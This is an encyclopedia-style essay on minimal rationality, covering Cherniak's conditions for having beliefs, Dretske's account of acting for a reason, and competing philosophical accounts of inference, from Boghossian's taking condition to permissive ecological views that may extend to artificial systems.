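# Minimal rationality in perception and cognition, and whether artificial systems can have it

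## What is minimal rationality?

Minimal rationality is the least that a system or process must do to count as rational at all. Philosophers use the phrase for several proposals because they disagree about what the minimum is needed for: having beliefs, acting for a reason, or making an inference or even a visual experience open to criticism. On all of these proposals, rationality requires less than full reasoning, in which a person deliberately draws a conclusion from premises and is aware of doing so. If something less is enough, young children, other animals, and some processes in human vision may qualify. This raises the question of whether an artificial neural network that has learned to classify images could qualify too.

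According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, rationality is among the most central concepts in cognitive science and among the least well defined. Some writers use the term broadly, to mean something close to intelligence or reasonableness, and others use it narrowly, to mean following the standards that make reasoning justifiable. In both senses, rationality is tied to having a mind, because anyone who attributes a belief to a person, an animal or a machine expects it to behave in a way that fits the belief.

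### The stick in the water

A woman looks at a stick standing half in a pond. It looks bent at the waterline because light changes direction as it passes from water into air. She put the stick there herself and knows it is straight, but it still looks bent.

Her belief that the stick is straight is rational. If she came to believe, despite what she knows, that the water had bent the wood, that belief would be irrational, because standards of rationality apply to it and it falls short of them. If pollen from the bank made her sneeze, the sneeze would be arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because those standards do not apply to sneezes. Philosophers call a state rationally evaluable when standards of rationality apply to it, as they do to beliefs.

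It is harder to say whether the stick's bent look can be rational or irrational. The look is misleading, but that alone doesn't make it irrational. A traveller who carefully reads a misprinted timetable forms a false belief without being irrational. On the traditional view, the look is like the sneeze, something that merely happens to the woman, and only the beliefs she goes on to form can be assessed as rational or irrational. Several philosophers in this debate reject that view.

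A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, a perception or an action. The stick felt straight in the woman's hand, which is a reason for her to believe that it is straight. A cause need not be a reason, since a blow to the head might produce the same belief without counting in its favour. People can also have a good reason and not use it. The woman might know about refraction but believe that the stick is straight only because a fortune-teller told her so.

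Epistemic rationality, the rationality of belief, concerns reasons that bear on what is true, while practical rationality concerns reasons that bear on what to do. If the woman wants the stick back, her desire and her belief about where it lies give her a practical reason to reach for a certain spot in the water. A practical reason to believe something may not be an epistemic reason to believe it. If someone offers her a thousand pounds to believe that the stick is bent, the offer gives her a practical reason to acquire the belief, if she can, but no evidence that it is true.

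A further distinction is between a state and the process that produced it. A belief reached by tossing a coin may still fit the evidence. The person then ought to have the belief, even though she formed it in a bad way. The pond case is roughly the reverse. The process that produces the bent look works well almost everywhere, because light mostly travels to the eye in straight lines, but it gives a wrong result in water.

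That process is also not something the woman does. She sees the stick, remembers planting it and concludes that it is straight. Philosophers call such things personal because they belong to the whole subject. The processing in her retina and visual cortex that produces the experience is subpersonal, meaning that it happens in a part of her and she could not report it. One of the main disputes is whether rational standards can apply to subpersonal processes. Another is about the nature of inference. An inference is at least a transition from some mental states to another that they support, but some philosophers think the thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion.

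The last term, informational encapsulation, is a mental system's partial or complete inability to use information stored outside it. The woman knows that the stick is straight, but her visual system doesn't use that knowledge, so the illusion persists. A belief that persisted despite contrary knowledge in this way would look dogmatic. It is disputed whether the visual system's inability to use the knowledge excuses it from the same criticism.

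### How much logic a believer needs

The best-known attempt to set a minimum starts from belief rather than perception. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all, and he expanded his answer into a book of the same title in 1986. He begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and watches where the opponent runs. The trick relies on Holmes's assumption that his opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes fire would destroy it, and has enough sense to act accordingly. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing in front of a car makes similar assumptions about the driver.

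On what Cherniak calls the assent theory, a person believes exactly those statements that she would affirm. This is a null condition on rationality, meaning that having beliefs requires no rationality at all. A believer need never draw a conclusion, may contradict herself without limit, and need not act on her beliefs except to affirm them when asked. Holmes's opponent could sincerely affirm that the house is on fire and that fire destroys photographs, and still stay in her chair. Holmes could predict almost nothing about her actions from her beliefs.

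The other extreme is an ideal condition, which Cherniak finds, mostly unstated, in much of the philosophy of mind and in economics. An ideally rational agent would do everything that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. She would therefore have to draw every inference that seemed useful given those beliefs. Some systems of formal logic go further and assume deductive closure, on which a person believes all the logical consequences of her beliefs. There are infinitely many of these consequences, and most are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

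Cherniak has three objections to the ideal. First, it does not match how people ascribe beliefs. For generations, mathematicians wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. They did not find out, but nobody concluded that they did not really accept the axioms. Second, the ideal would make prediction hopeless, because no human being would count as having beliefs for Holmes to use. Third, it would be irrational for a creature with limited time to try to meet the ideal, since checking that every action was the best one would take up the time it needs to stay alive. Cherniak calls people's fixed limits on memory, thinking and time the "finitary predicament", and a being with the resources of a whole galaxy would be in it too.

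Cherniak's minimal condition is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would try some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. He argues for this condition by elimination. People predict one another from beliefs and desires, which they could not do under either the null condition or the ideal one, so the condition they rely on must lie in between. This is a strong argument that some middle level exists, but it gives little guidance about where that level lies, and most of Cherniak's later difficulties result from this. He adds that the agent must also refrain from enough of the inappropriate actions. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually do a few things that suited any given set of beliefs.

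Cherniak derives a requirement on inference from this general condition. Suppose a woman who lives below a dam and does not want to drown believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she could never put the two beliefs together, she could never flee because of them. Someone who never combined her supposed beliefs in this way would not have beliefs. So a believer must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to her, which means she must be able to pick out inferences worth attempting and carry them through. A creature that only went from "p" to "p and p", and then to longer repetitions, would reason soundly but fail this requirement, because it would make none of the useful inferences.

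If choosing a useful inference always took another inference, the choosing would never end. Cherniak concludes that much of the selection must fall to nonconscious mechanisms that involve no reasoning, which a person may have learned or which natural selection may have built in. He also does not require language for inference. When beliefs and desires cause an action "in the right way", he counts the action itself as drawing a conclusion, so a child who cannot yet speak can infer.

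Minimal rationality also requires a believer to remove some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions that arise among her beliefs. Cherniak expects people to have many contradictions, because they recall different beliefs in different situations and seldom have the conflicting ones in mind together.

### What it would cost to check everything

The 1986 book puts a figure on the limits. A person who wants to be sure that her beliefs are consistent can use a truth table, which lists every way in which the statements involved could be true or false, one to a line, and look for a line on which all her beliefs come out true. Each independent statement doubles the table:

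2 statements: 2² = 4 lines

10 statements: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines

138 statements: 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines

Cherniak imagines a computer checking a truth table for 138 independent propositions. It checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and runs for twenty billion years, an accepted estimate of the age of the universe when he wrote. In that time, about 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it could check some 10⁴¹ lines, which is not enough to finish the table. A person has far more than 138 independent beliefs about the world.

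The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* misdescribes this calculation. It says that 140 beliefs give about 1.4 × 10⁴² "pairs of beliefs" to compare, but that number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of lines in the truth table. There are only 9,730 pairs, which any computer could check in an instant. Checking pairs would miss some contradictions, however. "It is raining", "if it rains the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" cannot all be true, though any two of them can. The work grows so fast because a contradiction can involve a group of beliefs of any size.

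The example does depend on a clumsy method. Checking a set of statements for consistency is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes, a case of a standard problem in computer science known as SAT, short for satisfiability. Programs for solving it often deal quickly with problems far larger than 138 statements. No known method, though, avoids explosive growth on the hardest cases, so the point survives in a more careful form: nobody can count on being able to clear every contradiction out of her beliefs. In the book Cherniak draws a moral for psychology as well. Quick rules of thumb that sometimes give the wrong answer need not be irrational, since a creature that insisted on guaranteed methods would seize up. (The study of how limited agents ought to decide, under the name of bounded rationality, has a literature of its own.)

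### Where to set the pass mark

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already asked what could guide the choice of a standard short of perfection. Cherniak answers that psychology does. People have a working knowledge of which inferences are easy for humans and which are hard, and they expect others to make the easy ones. They also know something about memory. Someone who is thinking at the same time that she is playing the trumpet and that her trumpet-playing angers the landlord must surely conclude that the landlord will be angry. If she learned the two facts months apart and has never put them together, failing to draw that conclusion counts much less against her rationality.

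This makes the minimum depend on the kind of creature. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak maintains that very little of what is easy for humans can be shown in advance to be easy for every agent. He treats the required logical ability as a cluster, and an agent may lack much of it but not all. *The Universality of Logic* argues against him that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so no correct theory of what a rational creature finds feasible could rank those as too difficult. Cherniak's 1981 paper had left open whether there are such abilities, with the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" as the most likely candidate. A creature that could not manage that step would need some other way to apply a general belief to a particular case, and it is hard to say what that would be.

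Another worry is that the conditions are too weak. The philosopher Anthony Appiah doubted whether they were rich enough to characterise agency, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt with someone who removes a few contradictions from her beliefs, but only on Tuesdays. She technically meets the consistency condition, but something is plainly wrong with her. The theory of human memory helps by specifying when a person ought to notice a contradiction. However, it describes a typical human being, so it is unclear what to require of someone whose memory is much better or worse.

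Some of the Tuesday reasoner's faults are not failures of minimal rationality. Cherniak separates the inferences that a creature must make to have beliefs from the larger set that it ought to make. A person is pragmatically rational if she draws all the inferences that are sound, feasible for her and useful in her own view. Nobody manages this all the time. Someone can forget the one obvious step that would finish her proof and still believe her premises. So minimal rationality in Cherniak's sense is a condition for having beliefs at all, and a person can easily meet it while reasoning badly enough to deserve criticism.

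The distinction also limits how far one objection counts against Cherniak. He relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to draw an inference she is unable to draw. The epistemologists Richard Feldman and Earl Conee think that epistemic standards can exceed a person's abilities. A mother may be psychologically unable to weigh the evidence against her son, even if that evidence means she should believe he is guilty. If they are right, Cherniak's account of what people ought to infer is too lenient. The objection doesn't affect his account of what it takes to have beliefs, because the mother clearly still has beliefs.

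Dennett and Donald Davidson raise the deeper objection that a person with inconsistent beliefs has no intelligible view of the world, since no possible world would fit those beliefs. Cherniak replies that above the threshold, a lapse makes a person no harder to understand, because her limited resources are a simple explanation for it. This is convincing for contradictions that are hard to spot. It is less convincing for someone who asserts two flatly opposed things at once, but Cherniak doesn't have to defend her, since that failure is the most serious kind on his theory of memory.

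The lower limit is less secure than the upper one. Cherniak argues that nothing could be predicted from the beliefs of a creature that made no inferences. One might reply that the creature could act on each belief directly. An observer who knew that it believed the dam was breaking could predict that it would run, without supposing that it had deduced anything. Cherniak can exclude this example only by counting the running itself as an inference, which saves the limit but means that it tells us rather little about logic.

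Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, thinks that Cherniak is not radical enough. He distinguishes two kinds of idealisation in science. Some are reversible and only change a quantity, as when a physicist ignores friction and later puts it back. Others are degenerate, meaning that they remove structure the theory needed and no later correction restores it. Hooker reads Cherniak as placing the traditional theories of rationality in the degenerate class, and he uses the distinction to rebut some of the common criticisms. This reading fits Cherniak's remark that ideal rationality often stands to real people as phlogiston theory, the abandoned chemistry of burning, stands to real gases. An agent with unlimited time need not decide what to think about next, so a theory of such an agent has no place for attention or memory management, and making the agent slightly less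 perfect does not restore them. Hooker concludes that we must depart further from formal theories of rationality than Cherniak contemplated, with consequences for the philosophy of science in particular.

In the final chapter of his book, Cherniak also argues that finite agents cannot arrive at a true and complete theory of the universe. *Cherniak on scientific realism* concludes that all three of his arguments are inadequate. The minimal conditions on belief do not depend on these arguments.

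### Doing something for a reason

Dretske (2006), in *Minimal rationality*, uses Cherniak's phrase differently, to mean doing something for a reason. A creature does something for a reason when its thought explains its behaviour by virtue of what the thought is about. The reason need not be a good one, and the creature need not have reasoned its way to it.

A man walks to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is beer in the fridge, but also because nerve impulses made his muscles contract. If the impulses are enough to account for every movement, it is unclear what the content of his thoughts adds to the explanation. In his earlier work, Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sound breaks the glass and would have done so even if the words had meant nothing. If thoughts cause behaviour only in that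 way, nobody ever does anything for a reason.

Dretske's solution relies on learning. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous butterfly with orange and black wings and gets sick. Even before that meal, seeing such wings put the bird's brain into a state that seldom occurred without them. In Dretske's terms, the state indicated the wings, but it had no particular influence on what the bird did. The sickness rewires the bird so that the state now makes it turn away. The state gained this effect because of what it indicated, since the sickness would not have changed its role if it had indicated green leaves instead. So to explain why the bird turns away when the state occurs, one has to mention what the state is about, whereas the soprano's words never gain an effect because of what they mean.

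The next day the bird sees a harmless butterfly with similar wings and mistakenly flies off without eating it. On Dretske's account, the bird has still acted for a reason, because what it took the butterfly to be explains why it left.

When a puff of air makes an animal blink, the blink protects the eye, so the behaviour is adaptive and in a loose sense sensible. But the connection between puff and blink is innate. Natural selection explains why so many animals have that wiring, since those without it fared worse. On Dretske's view, it does not follow that anything this animal registers about the puff explains why its eyelid closes. Its nerves would work as they do whatever had happened in its own life. So the blink, unlike the bird's unsuccessful action, is not done for a reason, even though it succeeds.

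Dretske draws the line at learning because learning makes the content of an internal state help explain an individual's behaviour. But natural selection also favours internal states for what they indicate, though more slowly and across generations. A philosopher who thinks a species' history can determine what a state is for will see no reason why that history can't also make the state's content explain behaviour. Dretske's reply depends on distinguishing why a population is full of animals wired in a certain way from why a particular animal is wired that way. The two questions are different, but it is less clear that the difference should decide whether a creature acts for reasons. Two birds might avoid the same butterflies in the same circumstances, one because it learned to and the other because it inherited the tendency, and on Dretske's view only the first has a reason.

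One may also doubt that learning is enough. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley agrees that an animal can have reasons of its own that it has never put into concepts, but she requires more flexibility. What the animal perceives must lead to action only in combination with what it intends, rather than produce a fixed response, and the animal must be able to try another means to an end when one fails. A bird that had learned to turn away from orange wings, but could do nothing else with what it saw, would meet Dretske's condition but not Hurley's.

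Cherniak's minimum and Dretske's are therefore minimums for different things. Cherniak assesses a whole system of beliefs and desires, rather than single actions, by whether enough of it is coherent for an observer to predict what its owner will do. Dretske assesses each piece of behaviour separately, by its history. A creature that had learned only one thing might do that thing for a reason, on Dretske's account, yet have far too few other beliefs and desires to satisfy Cherniak. Cherniak allows natural selection to supply habits of inference, so a creature born with all of them could satisfy him without ever learning anything, but on Dretske's account it would never have done anything for a reason. The two accounts overlap only where Cherniak requires that beliefs cause actions "in the right way". He refers his readers to Davidson for what the right way is, and Dretske's account of learning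 is an attempt to explain it.

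## Can there be inference without reasoning?

Cherniak's minimal believer has to make some inferences, and Cherniak thought that even a child who cannot yet speak can make them. He said much less about what distinguishes an inference from other cases of one thought leading to another, and philosophers who have since tried to say disagree widely. Some count a step in thought as an inference only if the thinker makes it for what she regards as a reason. Others count much of what happens in brains, and perhaps in single cells, as inference.

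Accounts of inference disagree about a case from Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning*. A man queuing at a post office hears the clerk tell another customer what a parcel will cost, and it strikes him that she is kind. He could not say what gave him the idea, but he is responding to her friendly, forthright manner, her facial expressions, her tone of voice and the way she handles the parcels. It is not obvious whether he has inferred that she is kind or the thought has merely come to him.

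### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, defends a demanding view, starting from a simpler case. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. Her thinking is quick and nearly effortless, but it is conscious, and Boghossian regards it as something she does.

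Having the right thoughts in the right order is not enough for inference, since one thought can follow another by chance. It is not enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one either. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees a woman called Aline, drops his coffee because he believes he has seen her, and then believes that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first. Because the causal link in this example runs through the dropped coffee, Boghossian adds a case in which the link is direct. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer one from the other.

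Boghossian thinks the depressive does not take his first thought to support his second, and so does not infer one from the other. Under Boghossian's "taking condition", a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she does. The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because one recognises that other truths justify it. Boghossian loosens this to allow inferences from falsehoods and bad inferences.

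The condition also explains how there can be two kinds of inference. A scientist may not mind learning that her premises do not guarantee her conclusion, because she only took them to make it likely, whereas a mathematician would mind because she took hers to prove it. Without some such difference in what thinkers take their premises to do, there would only be two standards for judging inferences. The condition explains, too, why some inferences seem impossible and not merely unwise. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person cannot infer it from them in one step, because she cannot see the axioms as supporting it without the long proof in between.

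### The tortoise's regress

It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that some of one's beliefs justify another, the requirement is too demanding for children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree. This looks like reasoning, but the boy may have no concept of a premise or a justification. Taking might instead be a simpler belief, such as the belief that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet.

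Lewis Carroll showed the danger in this in 1895, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise grants the two premises of a simple proof in geometry but does not yet accept the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant one more thing, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. With the wet streets, the list would run:

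It rained last night.

If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

If both of those are true, the streets are wet.

If all three of those are true, the streets are wet.

Each added premise is true, but none brings the tortoise closer to the conclusion. If the woman's taking her premises to support her conclusion is just another premise, she will need a further taking to connect it with the rest, and so on without end, so she will never reach the conclusion about her shoes.

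Keeping the extra belief in the background instead of adding it to the premises doesn't help. A conclusion rests on its premises and not on background beliefs, and what it is for a conclusion to rest on something is just what Boghossian wants to explain. He then considers the idea that inferring is following a rule. Suppose a woman has a rule of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To follow the rule, and not just happen to act in line with it, she must answer because of the rule, so something in her mind must represent it. She then has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires her to answer, which is itself an inference. If inferring means following a rule and following a rule means inferring, each inference requires another one first, and nobody can begin.

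Treating rule-following as a mere tendency to behave as the rule requires would stop the regress, but Boghossian thinks the rule would then no longer guide the person, since following the rule should explain why she has the tendency. In 2012 he concluded that rule-following cannot be analysed in other terms. He added that reasoning might therefore be as hard to fit into a scientific view of the world as consciousness is. This consequence counts against the account, which is meant to cover reasoning as ordinary as choosing shoes.

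Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more hopeful. On his account, a thinker can come to take her premises to support her conclusion without an earlier inference, through a vivid impression that whenever premises of that form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Her taking can also guide her without a later inference, as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left guides the stroke without any reasoning on court. The example is good, but it also helps Boghossian's opponents. If a general intention can guide a stroke directly, they may ask why two beliefs about rain can't lead to a third just as directly, without any taking.

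Boghossian's answer depends on what he wants the notion of inference for. When a person infers, she makes her premises her reason for the conclusion, others can assess that reason as good or bad, and they can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Responsibility matters most. A person's digestion can also work well or badly, but nobody blames her for it, because she does not control it. Boghossian excludes the visual system, other animals and machines because they lack responsibility or control. He still counts the woman with the wet streets as inferring because, he says, she tacitly takes her premises to support her conclusion, even though she never consciously thinks so. Similarly, someone who has used a phone for years no longer thinks about the steps for unlocking it, but they still guide her, and she can usually recall them when the phone fails to respond.

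Several philosophers would rather give up the taking condition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's original paper, agrees that the difficulties Boghossian raises are serious if an account of inference must satisfy the condition, and concludes that it need not. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, allows that takings may be coherent but denies that they can explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, which is whether a theory can explain an oddity like the one G. E. Moore noticed in asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe it". It is similarly odd to conclude from the rain that the streets are wet while denying that the rain is any reason to think so. Boghossian believes that the taking condition explains this oddity best. But the oddity shows only that a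 thinker who draws an inference can't comfortably deny that her premises support her conclusion, not that she must already have affirmed that they do.

Boghossian (2012) considers only reasoning in which the thinker is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. The man at the post office cannot become aware of this, so his case is excluded. But he need not keep the belief blindly. Boghossian says that when a conclusion simply comes to someone, full rationality requires her to ask whether to endorse it, and to work out explicitly how the premises are supposed to lead to it.

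### Rules that nobody has to consult

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, approach inference as a psychological process to be picked out by how it works. They call its basic form a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is such a transition when it meets three conditions:

- Both states have a structure like that of a sentence, with separate parts in a definite arrangement.
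- A rule built into the architecture of the mind leads from states with the first structure to states with the second.
- Nothing else intervenes to produce the step.

The answer to the tortoise is that the rule is built into the mind's architecture. A mind has a rule built in if, whenever it forms thoughts that fit the rule's "if" part, it goes on to form the thought that fits the "then" part, unless something interferes. The mind doesn't store the rule as a thought and look it up, so the rule isn't an extra premise that has to be connected with the others. Having a rule built in differs from merely tending to act in line with it, because it depends on what the mind would do if nothing went wrong. A tired or damaged mind might have the rule but seldom act in line with it.

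The account does not require consciousness, voluntary control or a separate state of taking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite experiments in its favour. In one, by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), people read a conditional sentence, such as "if there's a 3 then there's an 8", for two and a half seconds. The 3 then appeared for a twentieth of a second between masking patterns, too briefly for them to notice it. This made the 8 easier for them to process, but flashing the 8 did not make the 3 easier, as one would expect if people unconsciously drew the valid conclusion and not the invalid one. In another, by Handley and colleagues (2011), people judged either whether a conclusion followed from its premises or whether it was believable. When a valid argument led to an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, judgments of believability became slower and less accurate, while judgments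 of logic were hardly affected.

An associationist could object that the sentence in the first experiment puts the 3 before the 8, which may briefly link them in that direction. *Non-Inferential Transitions*, a later paper by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, discusses links that are stronger in one direction than the other. For example, "ulterior" brings "motive" to mind faster than "motive" brings "ulterior". But reading one sentence for a couple of seconds would be very little training for such a link, and the objection does not explain the second experiment.

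Inference and association differ most clearly in what can change them. If someone learns that bananas are really red, and that her past experience of them was an elaborate hoax, she will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But if an odd experiment has led her to associate Donald Trump with the explosion of the sun, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the association. She has to encounter each of them repeatedly without the other. Association also fails the second condition, because it doesn't depend on the logical form of a thought. "That is not a brown cow" brings to mind whatever she associates with brown and with cows, as if the "not" were missing.

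Mental images fail for a different reason. A sentence has to be cut in the right places to give meaningful parts, but any piece of a picture of a banana is a picture of part of the banana. The picture has no separate part for "yellow" that it shares with a picture of a yellow car, because each region shows colour and shape together. A logical rule has to apply to any two thoughts of the right form, whatever they are about, and images have no such form. Joining an image of something red to an image of something square is therefore not an inference from "it is red" and "it is square" to "it is red and square", though it may look like one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that rules about particular colours, shapes and angles must govern images. They think this explains why people take longer to compare two tilted shapes the more the tilts differ, since the mind has to turn one image through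 all the angles in between.

On this account, whether the man in the queue has made an inference therefore depends on facts about his brain that he can't report. If his mind matches a picture-like impression of the clerk against stored examples of kind people, he has not inferred that she is kind. If it first turns the impression into something like a description, and also holds the thought that someone who fits the description is kind, the step from the description to her kindness can be an inference, but the step from the impression to the description cannot. Even a seemingly obvious step, such as the one from "the apple is red" to "the apple is coloured", counts as an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured.

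The account's narrowness is clearest with bad reasoning. Suppose someone believes that if it rained, the streets are wet. She sees that they are dry, but dry streets happen to make her think of rain, and she ends up believing that it rained. Most people would call that a terrible inference, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count it as an association and therefore not an inference. They need a separate theory to cover conclusions that the premises only make likely. On that theory, the mind calculates with probabilities in a language-like code. They also leave aside when an inference justifies its conclusion. So even if they are right that no step from an image is an inference, some such steps may still be rational.

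Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can still find a place for taking. A logician might convince herself that the rule behind the wet-streets inference is invalid while her mind goes on obeying it. She differs from someone who makes the same step and is ready to think "it rained, therefore the streets are wet". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step that the thinker is disposed to endorse in this way a rich inferential transition. They deny that this disposition makes the step an intentional act. They point out that it is hard to imagine someone attending to both premises without distraction and deciding not to draw the conclusion. This is awkward for Boghossian, whose condition of responsibility requires that the thinker could have done otherwise. Someone making the wet-streets inference can refuse to think about the weather or give up one of her premises, but it is doubtful that she can keep both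 premises in mind and choose not to draw the conclusion.

### Responding without knowing to what

Siegel keeps Boghossian's interest in rational criticism but drops his requirement of self-awareness. In her view, the distinguishing feature of an inference is that the conclusion's rational standing depends on the premises. If timidity makes someone believe that she can't jump a puddle, and she concludes that she must walk round it, her conclusion is badly founded because that belief is.

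The man's judgment about the clerk depends on his grounds in the same way. He may have good grounds for treating a gentle manner as a sign of kindness, or poor ones, since the clerk might just move carefully out of habit, and his judgment is better or worse accordingly. Siegel adds a second case, in which a woman who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky. Without knowing it, she is responding to the salt, the greasy look, the fact that someone she dislikes loves pepperoni, and some arguments against eating meat. Her conclusion would weaken if the next bites were less salty, the shine turned out to come from the lights, her enemy gave up pepperoni and the arguments lost their force. Her conclusion is also worse because it rests partly on her enemy's tastes, which are a poor reason to find a food disgusting.

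These people can be ignorant in two ways. The man may know that he noticed the clerk's manner but not that it led him to his judgment, or he may not know that he noticed it at all. Keeping the taking condition requires a kind of taking that is possible despite such ignorance, and Siegel considers two candidates.

The man might take it that something about the clerk shows she is kind, even if he can't say what. But her voice and manner produce both this vague thought and his judgment; the thought does not produce the judgment. Alternatively, he might take exactly those features to support his judgment, without ever being able to discover that he does. That would fit the case, but it is hard to say what such a hidden state adds when he is already responding to the features, and it would still have to avoid Carroll's regress. Boghossian's tacit taking faces the same difficulty. Unlike the phone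 user, who can usually recover the steps that guide her, the man has no steps to recover.

Siegel concludes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information that produces a conclusion. In her view, the thinker need not think about why the information supports the conclusion, and acknowledges that support by responding. She compares this to being rightly angry after a conversation without knowing which remark caused the anger, or finding a joke funny without being able to say why.

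Her account still excludes many cases. A person who thinks "sixteen people fit in this room" and then "sixteen days till the next full moon" may be responding to the rhythm of the words. Someone who notices that it's getting dark and remembers to buy light bulbs may be responding only to the concept of darkness, so that any other thought about the dark could have prompted the same memory. A belief that there are pelicans nearby can lead a person to look for pelicans and see one, but she then believes it is a pelican because she sees it. Sometimes a person also fails to respond to information at all. In a virtual-reality experiment by Triesch and colleagues (2003), people had to set tall blocks aside. Some blocks shrank after being picked up, and many participants put them with the tall ones anyway, despite looking straight at them. Siegel supposes that they took in the new size but that their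 belief didn't respond to it. If they had instead noticed that a block was short and concluded from this that it was tall, they would have made a bad inference, because the response itself would have been bad.

This makes Boghossian's example of the depressive less clear. Siegel remarks that the man may well be inferring, from something like the thought that his fun is an anomaly. The example seems to show that causation isn't enough for inference only because Boghossian describes so little of what goes on in the man's mind.

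Siegel does not define the response that makes something an inference, and she doubts that other psychological notions could explain it. Her account therefore leaves responding unanalysed, just as Boghossian's leaves rule-following unanalysed. Her contrasts make her meaning clear enough in easy cases, but they don't settle the difficult ones. Perhaps the man in the queue had a kind aunt with a soft voice, and soft voices have made him think of kindness ever since. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test would help here. If his impression faded when he learned that the post office trains its clerks to speak softly, that would suggest he had been responding to evidence. If it stayed exactly as strong, his association of soft voices with his aunt would be the better explanation.

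### The most permissive account

In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Colombo and Laukaityte (2025) think that philosophers have made inference too intellectual to be useful to the scientists who talk about it. Psychologists describe perception as inference, an idea that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, and some biologists say that single cells infer the structure of their surroundings. Colombo and Laukaityte propose that an inference is a rationally evaluable transition from inputs and current representations to a later or output representation. On their account, it does not require conscious access, language, a language-like code in the brain or a mental logic.

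Calling a transition "evaluable" requires a standard for evaluating it. In a post that summarises the chapter, Laukaityte and Colombo take their standard from ecological rationality, which judges a process by how well it fits the environment in which it is used. A transition does well if it exploits regularities in the creature's surroundings, given the creature's goals, its state of energy or motivation and the information it already has. A transition also does better if it is fast, uses few resources and helps guide perception and action.

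On this view, the man in the queue has certainly made an inference, and his visual system very probably makes one too when it goes from a pattern of light to the shape of a smile. The account also differs from Siegel's over how good the man's judgment is. Suppose that soft-voiced clerks are nearly always kind, but he has no evidence of this and picked up the habit of trusting such voices from a foolish novel. His judgment looks poor by Siegel's standard, which focuses on what he has to go on, but good by an ecological standard, because it is quick, takes little effort and, in post offices at least, is usually right.

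Laukaityte and Colombo accept that their ecological standard mixes the rationality of belief with the rationality of action. They regard this as an advantage, since outside formal logic creatures draw conclusions in order to deal with the world. But separating the two lets us criticize inferences that are useful yet produce bad beliefs, which an ecological standard can't easily do. A hiker who takes every rustle for a snake may be safer for it, even though most of her beliefs about rustles are false and poorly supported.

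### Does everything infer?

One reader of the post objects that the permissive account is too broad, because if every system that turns inputs into outputs infers, then inference is no different from mere causation.

Laukaityte and Colombo address a narrower version of this objection, that their account confuses inference with association. They reply that there is no sharp line between the two. In their view, transitions lie on a continuum from merely causal, arational ones to conscious, linguistic inferences. Where a transition falls depends on the kind of system, the representations it draws on and the tasks its output serves. Researchers can then draw whatever distinctions their subject needs.

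This reply shows that the account can treat some inputs and outputs as non-inferential, but not which ones. The ecological standard can't settle that alone, because digestion, Boghossian's example, can also be fast, economical and well suited to its surroundings. Digestion is excluded because a stomach presumably does not go from one representation to another. So whether a process counts as inference depends mostly on what counts as a representation. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. If the bend represents the temperature and the position of the switch represents that the room is too cold, the thermostat seems to infer. Laukaityte and Colombo can deny that these are representations, and their talk of information relevant to an organism suggests how they might, though the temperature of a room is relevant to the person sitting in it. They leave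 open the possibility that some artificial systems infer.

Using the account to find the least that rationality requires raises a further difficulty. The account defines an inference as a transition that standards of rationality apply to, so it cannot explain why those standards apply by calling the transition an inference.

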